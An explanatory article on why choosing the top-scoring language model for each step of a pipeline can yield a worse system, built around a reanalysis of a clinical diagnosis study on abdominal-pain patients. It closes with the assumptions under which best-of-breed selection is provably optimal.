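# Why combining the best model for each step can make a worse AI system: the "optimization paradox" in modular pipelines

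## Modular AI pipelines and the practice of picking the best model for each step

A modular AI pipeline divides a task into steps and gives each step to a language model, which works on the output of earlier steps. Companies and researchers use these pipelines to process documents, write and check software, assemble news reports and suggest medical diagnoses. No language model is best at everything, so builders have to choose a model for each step. The obvious method is to test the candidates on every step and use the best one for each. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* that a diagnostic system built this way did worse than most of the alternatives, an effect they called the optimization paradox.

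### The parts of a pipeline

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The instructions and material it is given are called the prompt. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system driven by a language model that reasons, plans and acts in repeated cycles and adjusts to the results. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition, a prompt plus the model that executes it. The model is called the agent's backbone. Many so-called agents call a model only once and take no action in the world, so the plainer word "component" is useful for one model, with its prompt and settings, doing one step of a larger task.

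A home insurer might handle claims with three components. After a washing-machine hose bursts, a customer sends in a claim form, a plumber's report and a repair estimate of $4,200. The first component, a reader, condenses these documents into a short note giving the date, the cause, the rooms affected and the sum. The second, an analyst, receives the note and the policy text and produces a decision that the policy covers sudden leaks and that the insurer owes $3,700 after a $500 deductible. The third, a writer, turns the decision into a letter to the customer.

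In a handoff, one component passes its output to the next as input. The reader is upstream of the analyst, and the writer is downstream of it. Another program, the orchestrator, runs the components and carries out the handoffs. In this example, the orchestrator could be a few lines of ordinary code, but in more complex systems it is a language model that chooses the next step.

Each step passes limited information to the next. The analyst receives only the reader's note, not the rest of the customer's documents. Suppose the plumber mentioned that the hose had been dripping for months, and the policy excludes gradual leaks. The analyst can apply the exclusion only if the note includes the plumber's remark.

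The vocabulary in this field is loose. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, observe that researchers use "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "compound AI system" more or less interchangeably. Their own formal description treats any such system as a graph in which component *i* computes

*Y*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ; Θᵢ),

where *Y*ᵢ is its output, *X*ᵢ is its input, gathered from the components that feed it, and Θᵢ is its settings, including the prompt. A pipeline is the simple case in which the components work in a set order. The notation makes one consequence easy to see: a new model upstream changes *X*ᵢ for the components that depend on it, even though nobody has touched their settings.

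### Why builders divide the work

*ORCH* (2026) lists four standard reasons for splitting a task among agents. Each can specialize, several can work at the same time, one can make up for the failure of another, and the builder can add or remove agents as the task requires. Bedi and colleagues add that a modular system is easier to interpret and repair. If the insurer's letters start to contain the wrong sums, an engineer can check the reader's note and the analyst's decision to find where the error began. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a general move from single agents, which were good enough for narrow jobs such as answering common customer questions, to systems of several agents. News production, for example, now has systems in which separate agents gather reports, check facts and write the synthesis.

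Cost is another reason to use different models for different steps. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic published a guide to common designs. Willison's *Building effective agents* summarizes designs from the guide, including chaining, where one model call works on the output of another, and routing, where a first call sends easy jobs to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model.

Once the steps are separate, the builder can use a different model for each, and there is a good case for doing so. Developers train their models on different material and with different priorities, so each model has its own strengths. Cai and colleagues ran the same arrangement of agents on five benchmarks with different models, using one model for all the agents in each run. Before any prompt tuning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best average. It scored 78.3% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 70.2%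 for the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But Flash solved more of the programming problems, 38.2% to Pro's 32.8%, at about a third of the cost. These scores are for whole tasks, but models also have different strengths on the individual steps of a pipeline. When Bedi and colleagues tested eight models on three steps of a diagnosis, a different model did best on each step.

### Best-of-breed selection

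A best-of-breed system is a pipeline that assigns each step to the model that scores highest on it.

1. List the steps. The insurer has reading, analysis and writing.
2. Score every candidate model on each step, apart from the finished system. For the reader, this might be the share of facts it extracts correctly from 500 old claims whose details the staff have already recorded. For the analyst, it might be the share of correct decisions when it starts from a correct note. Each result is a component score.
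3. Take the model with the highest component score for each step.
4. Connect the winners.

Much of the method's appeal is that it requires far fewer tests than trying every combination. With *k* candidate models and *n* steps, a builder needs *n* × *k* component scores, while the number of possible systems is *kⁿ*. Eight models and three steps give 24 scores and 512 systems; ten models and five steps give 50 scores and 100,000 systems. Bedi and colleagues give the number of combinations as their reason for not testing every mix of different models. The method also suits the way organizations work, because separate teams or suppliers can each handle one step. When a new model comes out, the builder can score it on each step and swap it in wherever it scores highest.

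The four steps don't include measuring end-to-end performance, meaning how often the whole system reaches the right final result. For the insurer, that is how often the customer receives the correct decision with a correct explanation. The builder infers end-to-end performance from the component scores.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that a best-of-breed system can have lower end-to-end performance than a system that consists of lower-scoring components.

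To put it exactly, let *s*ᵢ(*m*) be the component score of model *m* on step *i*, and let *P*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) be the end-to-end performance of the pipeline that uses those models in that order. Best-of-breed selection picks, for each step, the model *b*ᵢ that maximizes *s*ᵢ. The claim is that some other combination *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ exists for which

*s*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) ≤ *s*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ) at every step, with strict inequality at one or more steps, yet *P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) > *P*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ).

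The insurer's readers show how this could happen. Reader A gets slightly more of the form's fields right than reader B, so it scores higher on a test that counts correct fields. But reader B often copies odd remarks from the plumber's report into its note. The analyst uses these remarks to catch claims for slow leaks that the policy excludes, and approves those claims when it works from A's notes instead. If those claims outnumber the ones mishandled because of B's extra field errors, the insurer is better off with B. This is a rank reversal, in which the model that scores higher on a step alone produces a worse system when used for that step.

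The word "can" makes the claim easy to satisfy. Among 512 systems, at least one is likely to beat the best-of-breed choice, and on a test set of limited size, luck alone would put a few above it. A builder needs to know how many of the alternatives do better, and by how much. The definition that Bedi and colleagues give is even looser. They write that excellent performance by the components "does not necessarily translate to high overall system performance", which would also be true of a best-of-breed system that did poorly on a task where every other system did worse. Cai and colleagues come closer to the strict version of the claim when they warn that searching for prompts and models separately can favor "locally attractive but system-level poor configurations", but they offer this as the motive for their joint search method and do not test whether it applies to best-of-breed selection.

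A component score and an end-to-end score measure different things under different conditions, so the model that ranks first on one may rank anywhere on the other. Bedi and colleagues call their result "counterintuitive", and it is a paradox only in that everyday sense, since it involves no logical contradiction. People expect that improving one part of a system while everything else stays the same will improve the whole or at worst leave it unchanged. That is true under some conditions, but in a pipeline everything else does not stay the same, because the components downstream now receive different input.

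### Several agents, or several answers

Whether a group of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, holding tools, prompts and computing budget constant. Groups ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on planning problems where each move constrains the next. Budgets matter a great deal in such comparisons because a group normally generates far more text than one agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) held constant the amount of reasoning text generated before answering. Across three model families and five ways of organizing a group, the single agent matched or beat the group unless it made sufficiently poor use of the material in its prompt. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, an untuned team running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro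 cost nearly six times as much as the same model working alone and averaged 68.2 against 66.7.

Best-of-breed selection happens after the builder has settled on a pipeline and its steps, when the only thing left to vary is which model does each step. A pipeline might outperform any single agent and still use the wrong mix of models.

Pooling is another arrangement, in which several models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question and a rule such as a majority vote combines the answers. It often helps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed results that Choi and colleagues had published for 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. On average, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and a majority vote over five runs 74.7%. Letting five agents debate their answers gave 71.5%, which was better than a single run but worse than the vote, which needed no discussion.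 The other voters in a pooled system can outvote one bad answer, but the insurer's system has only one reader, so a mistake in its note goes straight to the analyst.

### Ackoff's car and "changing anything changes everything"

The general idea is much older than language models. Its best-known form comes from Russell Ackoff, a management theorist who taught at the Wharton School. In *Re-Creating the Corporation*, Ackoff (1999) asks the reader to imagine gathering one of every car on the market, taking the best example of each essential part, such as the Rolls-Royce's motor, the Mercedes's transmission and the Buick's brakes, and assembling them. The result would not be a car at all, "because the parts don't fit together". Ackoff had been using the example for years. *Systems thinking and quality* recounts a version from a 1994 talk, in which a group of experts picks the parts. In *A Lifetime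 of Systems Thinking*, published in The Systems Thinker, Ackoff said he had used a shorter variant, a Rolls-Royce engine in a Hyundai, "ad nauseum".

The car example illustrates the principle that a system's performance comes from how its parts interact. In *Idealized Design*, Ackoff (1993) wrote that one can prove rigorously that the whole may suffer when each part of an organization improves independently of the parts it interacts with. The short argument there rests on a premise about what systems are and uses no measurements. The claim that the whole "may suffer" is defensible, but Ackoff tended to overstate it. The book says that improving the parts separately usually fails to improve the whole, and in the talk Ackoff was "absolutely sure" of it. A thought experiment about cars cannot show how often this happens.

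The analogy is also weaker for language models. Mismatched car parts are obvious during assembly because the motor will not go in, but language models nearly always fit together because each takes in text and puts out text. A badly matched pipeline therefore still runs and produces a fluent letter to the customer, so the builder can discover the problem only by checking the results.

Machine-learning engineers reached a similar view through maintaining their own systems. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google put it as a maxim: "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were writing mainly about the inputs to a single trained model. If the values of one input shift, the weights the model gives all the others may shift too, so nobody can improve one input in isolation. They extended the point to systems that pool the outputs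 of several models, where a more accurate model can lower the accuracy of the group if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

Their example of an upstream signal is closer to a pipeline. Suppose a model has learned to compensate for a systematic error in a signal it receives. If another team then corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model keeps compensating and its results get worse. Language models in a pipeline usually are not retrained on each other's output, but their builders do something comparable by hand. If an engineer has spent weeks adjusting the analyst's prompt to handle reader B's quirks, switching to a better reader may undo part of that work.

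## The clinical diagnosis study that named the effect

Bedi and colleagues at Stanford released their study as a preprint in June 2025. They built 34 diagnostic systems from eight language models and tested them all on the same patient records. The best-of-breed system ranked 31st. They blame this on a mismatch between models from different families, which they think disrupted the flow of information. The tables in their appendix suggest a simpler cause, that the model that won the first step ordered too few tests. The score used to select that model favors models that order few tests.

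The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the accuracy figures are out of date. Comparing the systems is still useful because they were all tested on the same patients and used models of roughly the same generation.

### The patients and the three steps

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, assembled the cases from records at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their dataset, MIMIC-CDM, covers 2,400 people who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each had one of four diseases: appendicitis (957 patients), cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder (648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis, inflamed small pouches in the wall of the colon (257). A system that always answered "appendicitis" would be right in 40% of cases.

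To avoid revealing the answer, Hager and colleagues dropped patients whose history already named the disease, blanked out other mentions of it, and kept only the "findings" section of each radiology report, since the conclusions often contained the diagnosis. A model starts with the patient's account of the illness and must request all other information.

Diagnosis is much harder when a model has to request the information it needs. When Hager and colleagues gave three older models, Llama 2 and two relatives, all the relevant information at the start, the models diagnosed between 58.8% and 67.8% of patients correctly. When they had to request the information themselves, each model's accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. Among doctors who had full information on a sample of 80 patients, the German residents averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%.

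Bedi and colleagues divided the work among three components. A gatherer requests physical examinations, laboratory tests and imaging. An interpreter labels each laboratory value high, normal or low. A diagnostician then ranks five possible diseases. One of their example patients is a 27-year-old man whose pain has settled in the lower right of his abdomen. The gatherer might order a blood count, the interpreter would label the white-cell count high, the gatherer would then order a CT scan, and the diagnostician would rank appendicitis first.

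The gatherer had up to ten turns and decided when to stop. The diagnostician could not order anything, so it had to work with the information the gatherer had collected. In every system, a separate copy of the model GPT-4o looked up the requested results in the patient's record.

### How the study chose the best model for each step

The candidate models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Gemini-2.0-Flash from Google (here Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash), Claude-3.5-Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama-3.3-70b from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1. Bedi and colleagues set aside 20 cases for writing the prompts, then split the remaining 2,380 into two halves of 1,190 with the same mix of diseases. They used the development half to choose the components and the test half to compare the finished systems.

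On the development half, each model worked as a single agent and did all three steps itself. It received a score for each step.

| Model | Gathering: coverage-to-test ratio | Interpretation: lab values labeled correctly (%) | Diagnosis: correct disease ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.091 | 83.9 | **78.0** |
| GPT-4o | **0.107** | 84.2 | 76.5 |
| Claude | 0.097 | 83.9 | 75.1 |
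| Llama | 0.088 | 75.9 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.086 | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.082 | **85.4** | 74.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.082 | 79.8 | 72.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.081 | 81.6 | 61.6 |

The best-of-breed system therefore had GPT-4o as gatherer, GPT-4.1 as interpreter and Gemini Flash as diagnostician.

The gathering score needs some explanation. Medical guidelines recommend certain kinds of examination, laboratory test and imaging for each of the four diseases. Coverage is the share of these recommended categories in which the model requested at least one item. The score divides coverage by the average number of tests per patient:

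coverage-to-test ratio = coverage ÷ average tests per patient.

The ratio is meant to reward models that follow the guidelines without ordering tests the patient doesn't need, but a model can also raise it by stopping early. In the finished best-of-breed system, GPT-4o covered only 46% of the recommended categories, but it ordered just 3.62 tests per patient, for a ratio of 0.127. In the most accurate system, Gemini Flash covered 71% with 6.47 tests, for a lower ratio of 0.110.

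Bedi and colleagues foresaw the problem and required a coverage above 0.5. GPT-4o passed comfortably on the development half, with 0.64.

The diagnosis score has a different weakness: each model diagnosed patients from information it had collected itself, so the score mixes skill at diagnosis with skill at gathering information. It doesn't measure how well a model diagnoses from information another model gathered, which is the diagnostician's job in a pipeline. Gemini Flash's lead over GPT-4o was also small, about 18 patients out of 1,190.

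Bedi and colleagues ran the eight models as single agents and in 26 multi-agent systems. Eight of these systems were homogeneous, using one model in all three roles. Twelve were mixed, using two models, and six were heterogeneous, using three, including the best-of-breed system. The 26 systems are about 5% of the 512 possible combinations, and they aren't a random sample. The other heterogeneous systems used the next-best models for each step, so they closely resemble the best-of-breed one.

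### The results

On the test half, the best-of-breed system ranked the correct disease first for 67.65% of patients. The top system, which used Gemini Flash for gathering and interpretation and GPT-4o for diagnosis, reached 77.39%. The gap of 9.75 points (95% confidence interval 7.11 to 12.38) amounts to 116 patients. The best single agent, Gemini Flash, scored 75.63%. The best-of-breed system beat only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems and one of the eight single agents.

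The best-of-breed system often failed to list the correct disease at all. Its five suggestions included the correct disease for 79.2% of patients, compared with 88.6% for the top system. The gap between the two systems was largest for pancreatitis (54.2% against 67.6%) and appendicitis (81.1% against 93.6%).

The best-of-breed system still scored well on measures of process. It had a better coverage-to-test ratio than 80% of the other multi-agent systems and labeled laboratory values more accurately than 76% of them. Its laboratory tests would have cost Medicare, the US public insurer, $14.36 per patient, compared with $49.56 for the top system's. The lower cost isn't an independent success, because it resulted from GPT-4o ordering so few tests.

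Across all the systems, the coverage-to-test ratio was essentially unrelated to diagnostic accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.057 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.748). So Bedi and colleagues had chosen their gatherer using a score that did not predict which systems would diagnose patients correctly.

Dividing the work among agents didn't by itself raise diagnostic accuracy, either. Multi-agent systems won 52.9% of the pairwise comparisons on diagnosis, about what chance would give. The abstract's claim that they "generally outperformed single agents" holds for test ordering and laboratory interpretation.

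#### How much the choice of opponent inflates the gap

The headline comparison is between one system chosen in advance and the best of 26 systems, chosen after the test. The highest of 26 scores is probably partly due to luck, so it overstates how good that system is.

The published figures allow a rough correction for luck. The confidence interval implies that chance moves the difference between two systems by about 1.3 points, or a little under one point for each system. The scores are much more spread out than chance alone would make them. Without DeepSeek-R1's pipeline, an extreme outlier at 54%, their standard deviation is 2.9 points, and chance accounts for only about a tenth of the variance. The top system was 4.3 points above the average, so luck probably contributed around half a point, compared with about two points if all 26 systems were equally good. That would leave a gap of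 a little over nine points.

Two other comparisons avoid the problem. Gemini Flash was also the best single agent on the development half, so a builder could have picked it before seeing any test results, and it still beat the best-of-breed system by 8 points. The other 25 multi-agent systems averaged 72.5%, about 5 points above best-of-breed. For a builder, 5 points is a better estimate than 10 of how much worse the method does than an ordinary choice.

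### What went wrong with individual patients

Bedi and colleagues then went through all 1,190 test cases for the best-of-breed system and the top system, and counted the failures.

| Failure | Best-of-breed system | Top system |
|---|---|---|
| Invented test results | 165 (13.9%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Tried to order tests when not allowed to | 165 (13.9%) | 9 (0.8%) |
| Stopped gathering with essential information missing | 84 (7.1%) | 23 (1.9%) |

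In their account, GPT-4o would end the information gathering too soon. Gemini Flash, lacking the data it needed for a diagnosis, would then try to order more tests. The pipeline had no way to return test results at that stage, and Gemini Flash made them up. In a medical system, this is much worse than a wrong guess based on real data, because a doctor could mistake an invented lab value for a real one.

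In 174 cases the top system was right and the best-of-breed system was wrong. Of these, 81 involved invented results, 63 involved too little information and 30 had other causes. The top system was right about 116 more patients overall, so the best-of-breed system must have been right in 58 cases where the top system was wrong.

Bedi and colleagues conclude from this that the paradox comes from "fundamental agent compatibility issues rather than individual component deficiencies". They argue that model families differ in their training, sensitivity to prompts and output format, so information can get lost or misread when a model from one family passes it to a model from another. They support this by comparing median accuracy, which was 74.3% for homogeneous systems (excluding DeepSeek-R1's), 74.8% for mixed systems and 71.2% for heterogeneous systems. The differences were not statistically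 significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they were large relative to the spread within each group.

Hager and colleagues found that changing the order in which a model received the same information could shift its accuracy on one disease by as much as 18 points. If order matters that much, the style of another model's output might matter too.

However, one piece of the supporting evidence is circular. Bedi and colleagues point out that the top system's "compatible" agents had no failures from invented results in the 174 cases, but these are by definition cases that the top system got right.

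### Were the models incompatible?

The appendix gives the accuracy and ordering patterns of all 34 systems, which is enough to test the explanation. The comparisons in this part are calculated from those tables and do not appear in the paper.

Sorting the 26 multi-agent systems by gatherer reveals a strong pattern.

| Gatherer | Systems | Accuracy (%) | Coverage | Lab tests per patient | Imaging studies per patient |
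|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 77.0 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 3 | 75.9–77.4 | 0.71 | 4.2–4.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 3 | 74.7–75.0 | 0.62–0.63 | 5.6–5.7 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Claude | 4 | 73.2–76.2 | 0.79–0.80 | 5.9–6.0 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Llama | 4 | 72.4–75.4 | 0.81–0.83 | 5.8–6.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 69.2–71.8 | 0.59–0.60 | 4.9–5.0 | 0.9–1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 67.4–71.9 | 0.45–0.46 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.1–1.3 |
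| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 54.0 | 0.76 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

All seven systems with GPT-4o as gatherer scored between 67.4% and 71.9%, whatever models did the other two steps. All 15 systems with o3-mini, Claude, Llama or either Gemini model as gatherer scored higher than those seven.

GPT-4o's coverage inside the pipeline was about 0.46, below the minimum of 0.5 for a model to be eligible for the job. Its coverage had already dropped when it worked alone, from 0.64 on the development half to 0.52 on the test half. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large between two matched groups of 1,190 patients, so something about the runs probably differed. Coverage fell by another 0.06 when GPT-4o moved from working alone to gathering for the pipeline. None of the other seven models' coverage fell noticeably with the same change, and several covered a good deal more.

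The prompts may be part of the reason. A model working as a single agent had instructions to stop asking for information once it was confident enough to give a diagnosis, while a gatherer had instructions to stop once it was confident enough to declare itself done. The second condition is easier to meet for a model that doesn't have to make the diagnosis. This is a guess, since the study did not vary the prompts.

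#### Separating the gatherer from the mix of backbones

Four of the six heterogeneous systems used GPT-4o as gatherer and scored between 67.4% and 71.9%, while the two that used other gatherers scored 72.8% and 73.2%. GPT-4o did well as a diagnostician, but no heterogeneous system used it in that role, while ten of the twelve mixed systems did. The low median for heterogeneous systems could therefore come from having a poor gatherer and a weaker diagnostician more often, even if the backbones had no trouble working together.

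Some of the systems differ in only one component. The best-of-breed system combines GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash. Replacing its gatherer, GPT-4o, with Claude raises accuracy from 67.65% to 73.19%, and replacing it with Llama raises accuracy to 72.77%. These two systems should suffer more from incompatibility than the original, because their models come from three different companies, while the original's first two both come from OpenAI. Yet changing the gatherer closes more than half of the gap to the top system.

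Another set of six systems uses GPT-4o as both interpreter and diagnostician and varies only the gatherer. Gemini Flash gives 77.3%, Claude 76.2%, Llama 75.4%, Gemini Pro 74.8%, GPT-4o 71.0% and GPT-4.1 69.3%. The all-GPT-4o system comes fifth, but it should be near the top if a shared backbone were a major advantage. The system with GPT-4.1, the only other one whose models all come from a single company, comes last.

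The compatibility account does not easily explain the top system's result, because that system switches between companies as often as the best-of-breed system does. Each switches once, before the diagnosis. The top system passes from a Google model to an OpenAI model, and the best-of-breed system passes in the opposite direction.

#### How much is left for interaction

Four systems are enough to roughly estimate how much the gatherer, the diagnostician and their pairing each contribute to the gap.

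| | Gemini Flash diagnoses | GPT-4o diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini Flash gathers** | 75.88% | 77.39% |
| **GPT-4o gathers** | 67.65% | 71.01% |

The four systems don't all use the same interpreter. The one in the top row uses Gemini Flash, the best-of-breed system uses GPT-4.1, and the remaining one uses GPT-4o. This probably matters little. The study includes seven sets of systems that differ only in their interpreter, and in five of these, accuracy varies by 0.6 points or less. The largest difference within any set is 1.7 points.

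Average accuracy is 76.6% with Gemini Flash as gatherer and 69.3% with GPT-4o, a difference of about 7 points. The choice of diagnostician makes a difference of about 2.4 points on average, in GPT-4o's favor.

An interaction effect is the part of a combination's performance that the separate effects of its components do not explain. GPT-4o beats Gemini Flash as diagnostician by 1.5 points when Gemini Flash gathers the information, and by 3.4 points when GPT-4o gathers it. Without an interaction, the two leads would be equal. They differ by about 2 points, which chance alone could easily produce with 1,190 patients.

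There is some reason to think the interaction is real. Gemini Flash seems to respond to missing data by inventing results, which would do the most harm when the gatherer leaves a lot out. But at least 81 of the 165 cases with invented results were not among the 84 that Bedi and colleagues counted as having too little information, so the diagnostician's own tendency to invent results must be part of the cause. Working out how large a part would require the failure counts for the all-Gemini-Flash pipeline. If Gemini Flash rarely invented results there, missing data would be the likely trigger.

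This is still an interaction between components, but it differs from the mismatch of "communication styles" that Bedi and colleagues describe. A diagnostician that fails when it lacks an important test would fail just as badly if a human had forgotten to order the test.

GPT-4o is the better diagnostician in both rows of the table, although Gemini Flash had the higher diagnosis score on the development half. GPT-4o also does better when Claude or Llama gathers the information, where systems with it as diagnostician beat those with Gemini Flash by about 3 points, albeit with a different interpreter. The most likely explanation is that Gemini Flash's high score as a single agent owed a lot to its own thorough information gathering. Best-of-breed selection attributed that score to its diagnostic ability and assigned the gathering to a different model.

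#### Data that nobody had collected

Bedi and colleagues explain in their appendix that each agent in the diagnostic pipelines received the patient's clinical context and the complete conversation up to that point. The diagnostician could read every result from the gatherer in its original form, whereas the insurer's analyst sees only the reader's note.

A handoff that passes everything on can't lose a test result, though the next model can still misread the history, and a long conversation in another model's style may be harder to use. When the best-of-breed system lacked information, it was mostly because GPT-4o had never requested it. The full history also helps explain why the interpreter made so little difference, since the diagnostician had the raw laboratory values as well as the labels.

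The missing items were mainly laboratory tests. GPT-4o requested 1.7 per patient in the best-of-breed system, and Gemini Flash requested 4.25 in the top system, but they requested almost the same number of imaging studies, 1.32 and 1.33. Bedi and colleagues emphasize missing imaging in pancreatitis cases. That may be right for the cases they looked at, because a shortage in one disease may not show up in averages over all patients. However, pancreatitis is the disease for which laboratory tests should matter most. The guidelines recommend measuring the pancreatic enzymes lipase and amylase, and Hager and colleagues found that imaging was the most useful information for their models in every disease except pancreatitis.

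Coverage would have been an imperfect score too, since more data isn't always better. Llama had the highest coverage of any gatherer, but its systems were less accurate than Gemini Flash's. GPT-4.1 covered more than GPT-4o and did no better, perhaps because it requested the least imaging. The older models that Hager and colleagues tested often diagnosed more accurately from the patient's history and a single type of examination than from everything at once. Even so, choosing the gatherer by coverage would have avoided the worst of the drop in accuracy. Llama had the highest coverage among the single agents on the test half, and the study ran a best-of-breed system with Llama as gatherer and the other two winners unchanged. That system scored 72.77%, about average. Component scores that don't measure what the system needs are a problem well beyond medicine.

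#### Two models that changed places

The results for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are even harder to predict from their scores as single agents. Alone, o3-mini scored 63.45% on the test half, the lowest of the eight, but as a homogeneous pipeline it scored 76.97%, the third-highest of all 34 systems.

Test counts in the appendix explain the improvement. As a single agent, o3-mini ordered 0.03 tests per patient, or about one for every 33 people, so it was diagnosing nearly everyone from their history alone. When it had a separate gathering step, with a prompt about collecting information, it ordered 5.39 tests per patient. The model had already been capable of gathering information, but best-of-breed selection would never have revealed this, because o3-mini had the lowest score of the eight models for both gathering and diagnosis.

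DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, fell from 73.95% alone to 53.95% as a homogeneous pipeline. This 20-point drop is the largest in the study from moving a model into a pipeline, and incompatible backbones can't explain it, because every component used DeepSeek-R1. Nor can a lack of tests, because coverage rose from 0.60 to 0.76. The cause could be badly formatted output, since the software allowed a component only one retry after a malformed response. Bedi and colleagues treated the result as an outlier and left it out of their comparison of homogeneous and heterogeneous systems.

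These two cases are stronger evidence for the general claim than the best-of-breed result is. They show that a model's performance as a single agent can be a very poor guide to its performance in a pipeline, even when that model fills every role. But they also undercut the advice to look for models that are compatible with each other, because a builder who followed it by using DeepSeek-R1 throughout would have built the worst system in the study.

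### Limitations and later work

Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that their patients came from one hospital and had one of four diseases, and that nobody has validated the result elsewhere. They also note that they chose each component by a single measure, and that their orchestrator was basic, without repeated reasoning or open-ended communication between the agents. This last limitation probably matters a good deal, because many real systems would let the diagnostician send a request back to the gatherer. When Gemini Flash tried to order tests in 165 cases, such a system could have supplied real results, and the best-of-breed system might not have performed unusually badly.

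No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison so far, and the study doesn't seem to have a later journal version. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in the journal *Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology*, nevertheless cites the preprint as evidence that the interfaces between agents "matter more than the agents themselves". The study doesn't support a claim that strong, because changing the gatherer while keeping the software and the other two models fixed moved accuracy by up to 8 points.

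Newer evidence from medicine also counts against the idea that models from different companies generally work badly together. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models discuss difficult cases under a supervising model. A team of OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Sonnet ranked the correct rare disease first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the best team of three copies of one model. On a second set of 165 complex case reports, the mixed team was ahead by only one patient. The benefit may therefore be small, but the results showed no sign of the penalty we would expect if the models' styles were incompatible. This setup differs from a pipeline, though, because all three models see the whole case and can correct one another, while a pipeline's diagnostician depends on a gatherer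 that has already finished.

Current models do better on this kind of task. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) includes a test on 599 patients with the same four diseases, also from the Boston hospital's records. The system misdiagnosed 111 of them in a single run, an accuracy of about 81%. It recognized 95.8% of appendicitis cases but only 70% to 73% of cases of each of the other three diseases, which remain hard to diagnose. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) has a larger benchmark of 10,000 cases and 19 conditions, on which the bigger models reached 82% to 88% when they had to request the information themselves. Neither project built a best-of-breed system, so it is unknown whether today's models would produce a gap like the one Bedi and colleagues found. If the main cause was a gatherer that stopped too early, the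 answer depends on whether newer models still do that and whether the people choosing them use a score that would detect it.

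## When the best parts must make the best whole

Under certain conditions, choosing the best model for each step provably gives the best system. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) state a version of these conditions in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* and build a selection method on them. The proof is short, and it is useful even when a pipeline breaks the conditions, because if a system that uses the best model for each step loses to another combination, at least one condition must be false, and the builder can look for it.

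### Three assumptions

Chen and colleagues call each component a module. They write *f* for an allocation, which assigns a model to every module, and *z* for a single task, such as one insurance claim. The system either gets the task right or doesn't, so its performance *p*(*f*, *z*) is 1 or 0. End-to-end performance is the average over tasks:

*P*(*f*) = E[*p*(*f*, *z*)].

Each module *i* also has a performance of its own, *p*ᵢ(*f*, *z*). This depends on the whole allocation, because a module's input comes from other modules. Write *f*[*i*→*k*] for the allocation *f* with module *i* switched to model *k*. The assumptions are then:

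1. System performance rises with each module's performance. For some function *h* that never falls when one of its inputs rises, *p*(*f*, *z*) = *h*(*p*₁(*f*, *z*), …, *p*ₙ(*f*, *z*)).
2. The ranking of models for a module does not depend on the other modules. If *p*ᵢ(*f*[*i*→*k*], *z*) ≥ *p*ᵢ(*f*[*i*→*k′*], *z*) for one allocation *f*, the same holds for every other allocation.
3. Improving one module never harms another. If *p*ᵢ(*f*[*i*→*k*], *z*) > *p*ᵢ(*f*[*i*→*k′*], *z*), then *p*ⱼ(*f′*[*i*→*k*], *z*) ≥ *p*ⱼ(*f′*[*i*→*k′*], *z*) for every module *j* and every allocation *f′*.

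Chen and colleagues support the idea that better modules make a better system with an analogy to computer hardware, where a better processor or memory often improves the whole machine. Ackoff used his car example to argue the opposite. Hardware parts work together because their makers build to shared standards, but nobody has written such a standard for the notes that one language model passes to another.

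### Why the assumptions are enough

Suppose the insurer processes a single claim with an arbitrary reader, analyst and writer. Because rankings don't depend on the other modules, the insurer can identify the best model for each step without knowing what the other two steps will use.

If the insurer switches to the best reader, the note improves. Since improving one module never harms another, the analyst and the writer do at least as well as before. No module has become worse, so the system hasn't either. The same reasoning applies when the insurer switches to the best analyst and then to the best writer, so the final system is at least as good as the original. Because this holds for any starting allocation, no other allocation can beat using the best model for every step.

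The argument holds only if one model is strictly better than the others at each step. If two readers write equally good notes, one set might still suit the analyst better. The rule that improving one module must not harm the others doesn't cover this case, because switching between equally good readers is not a strict improvement.

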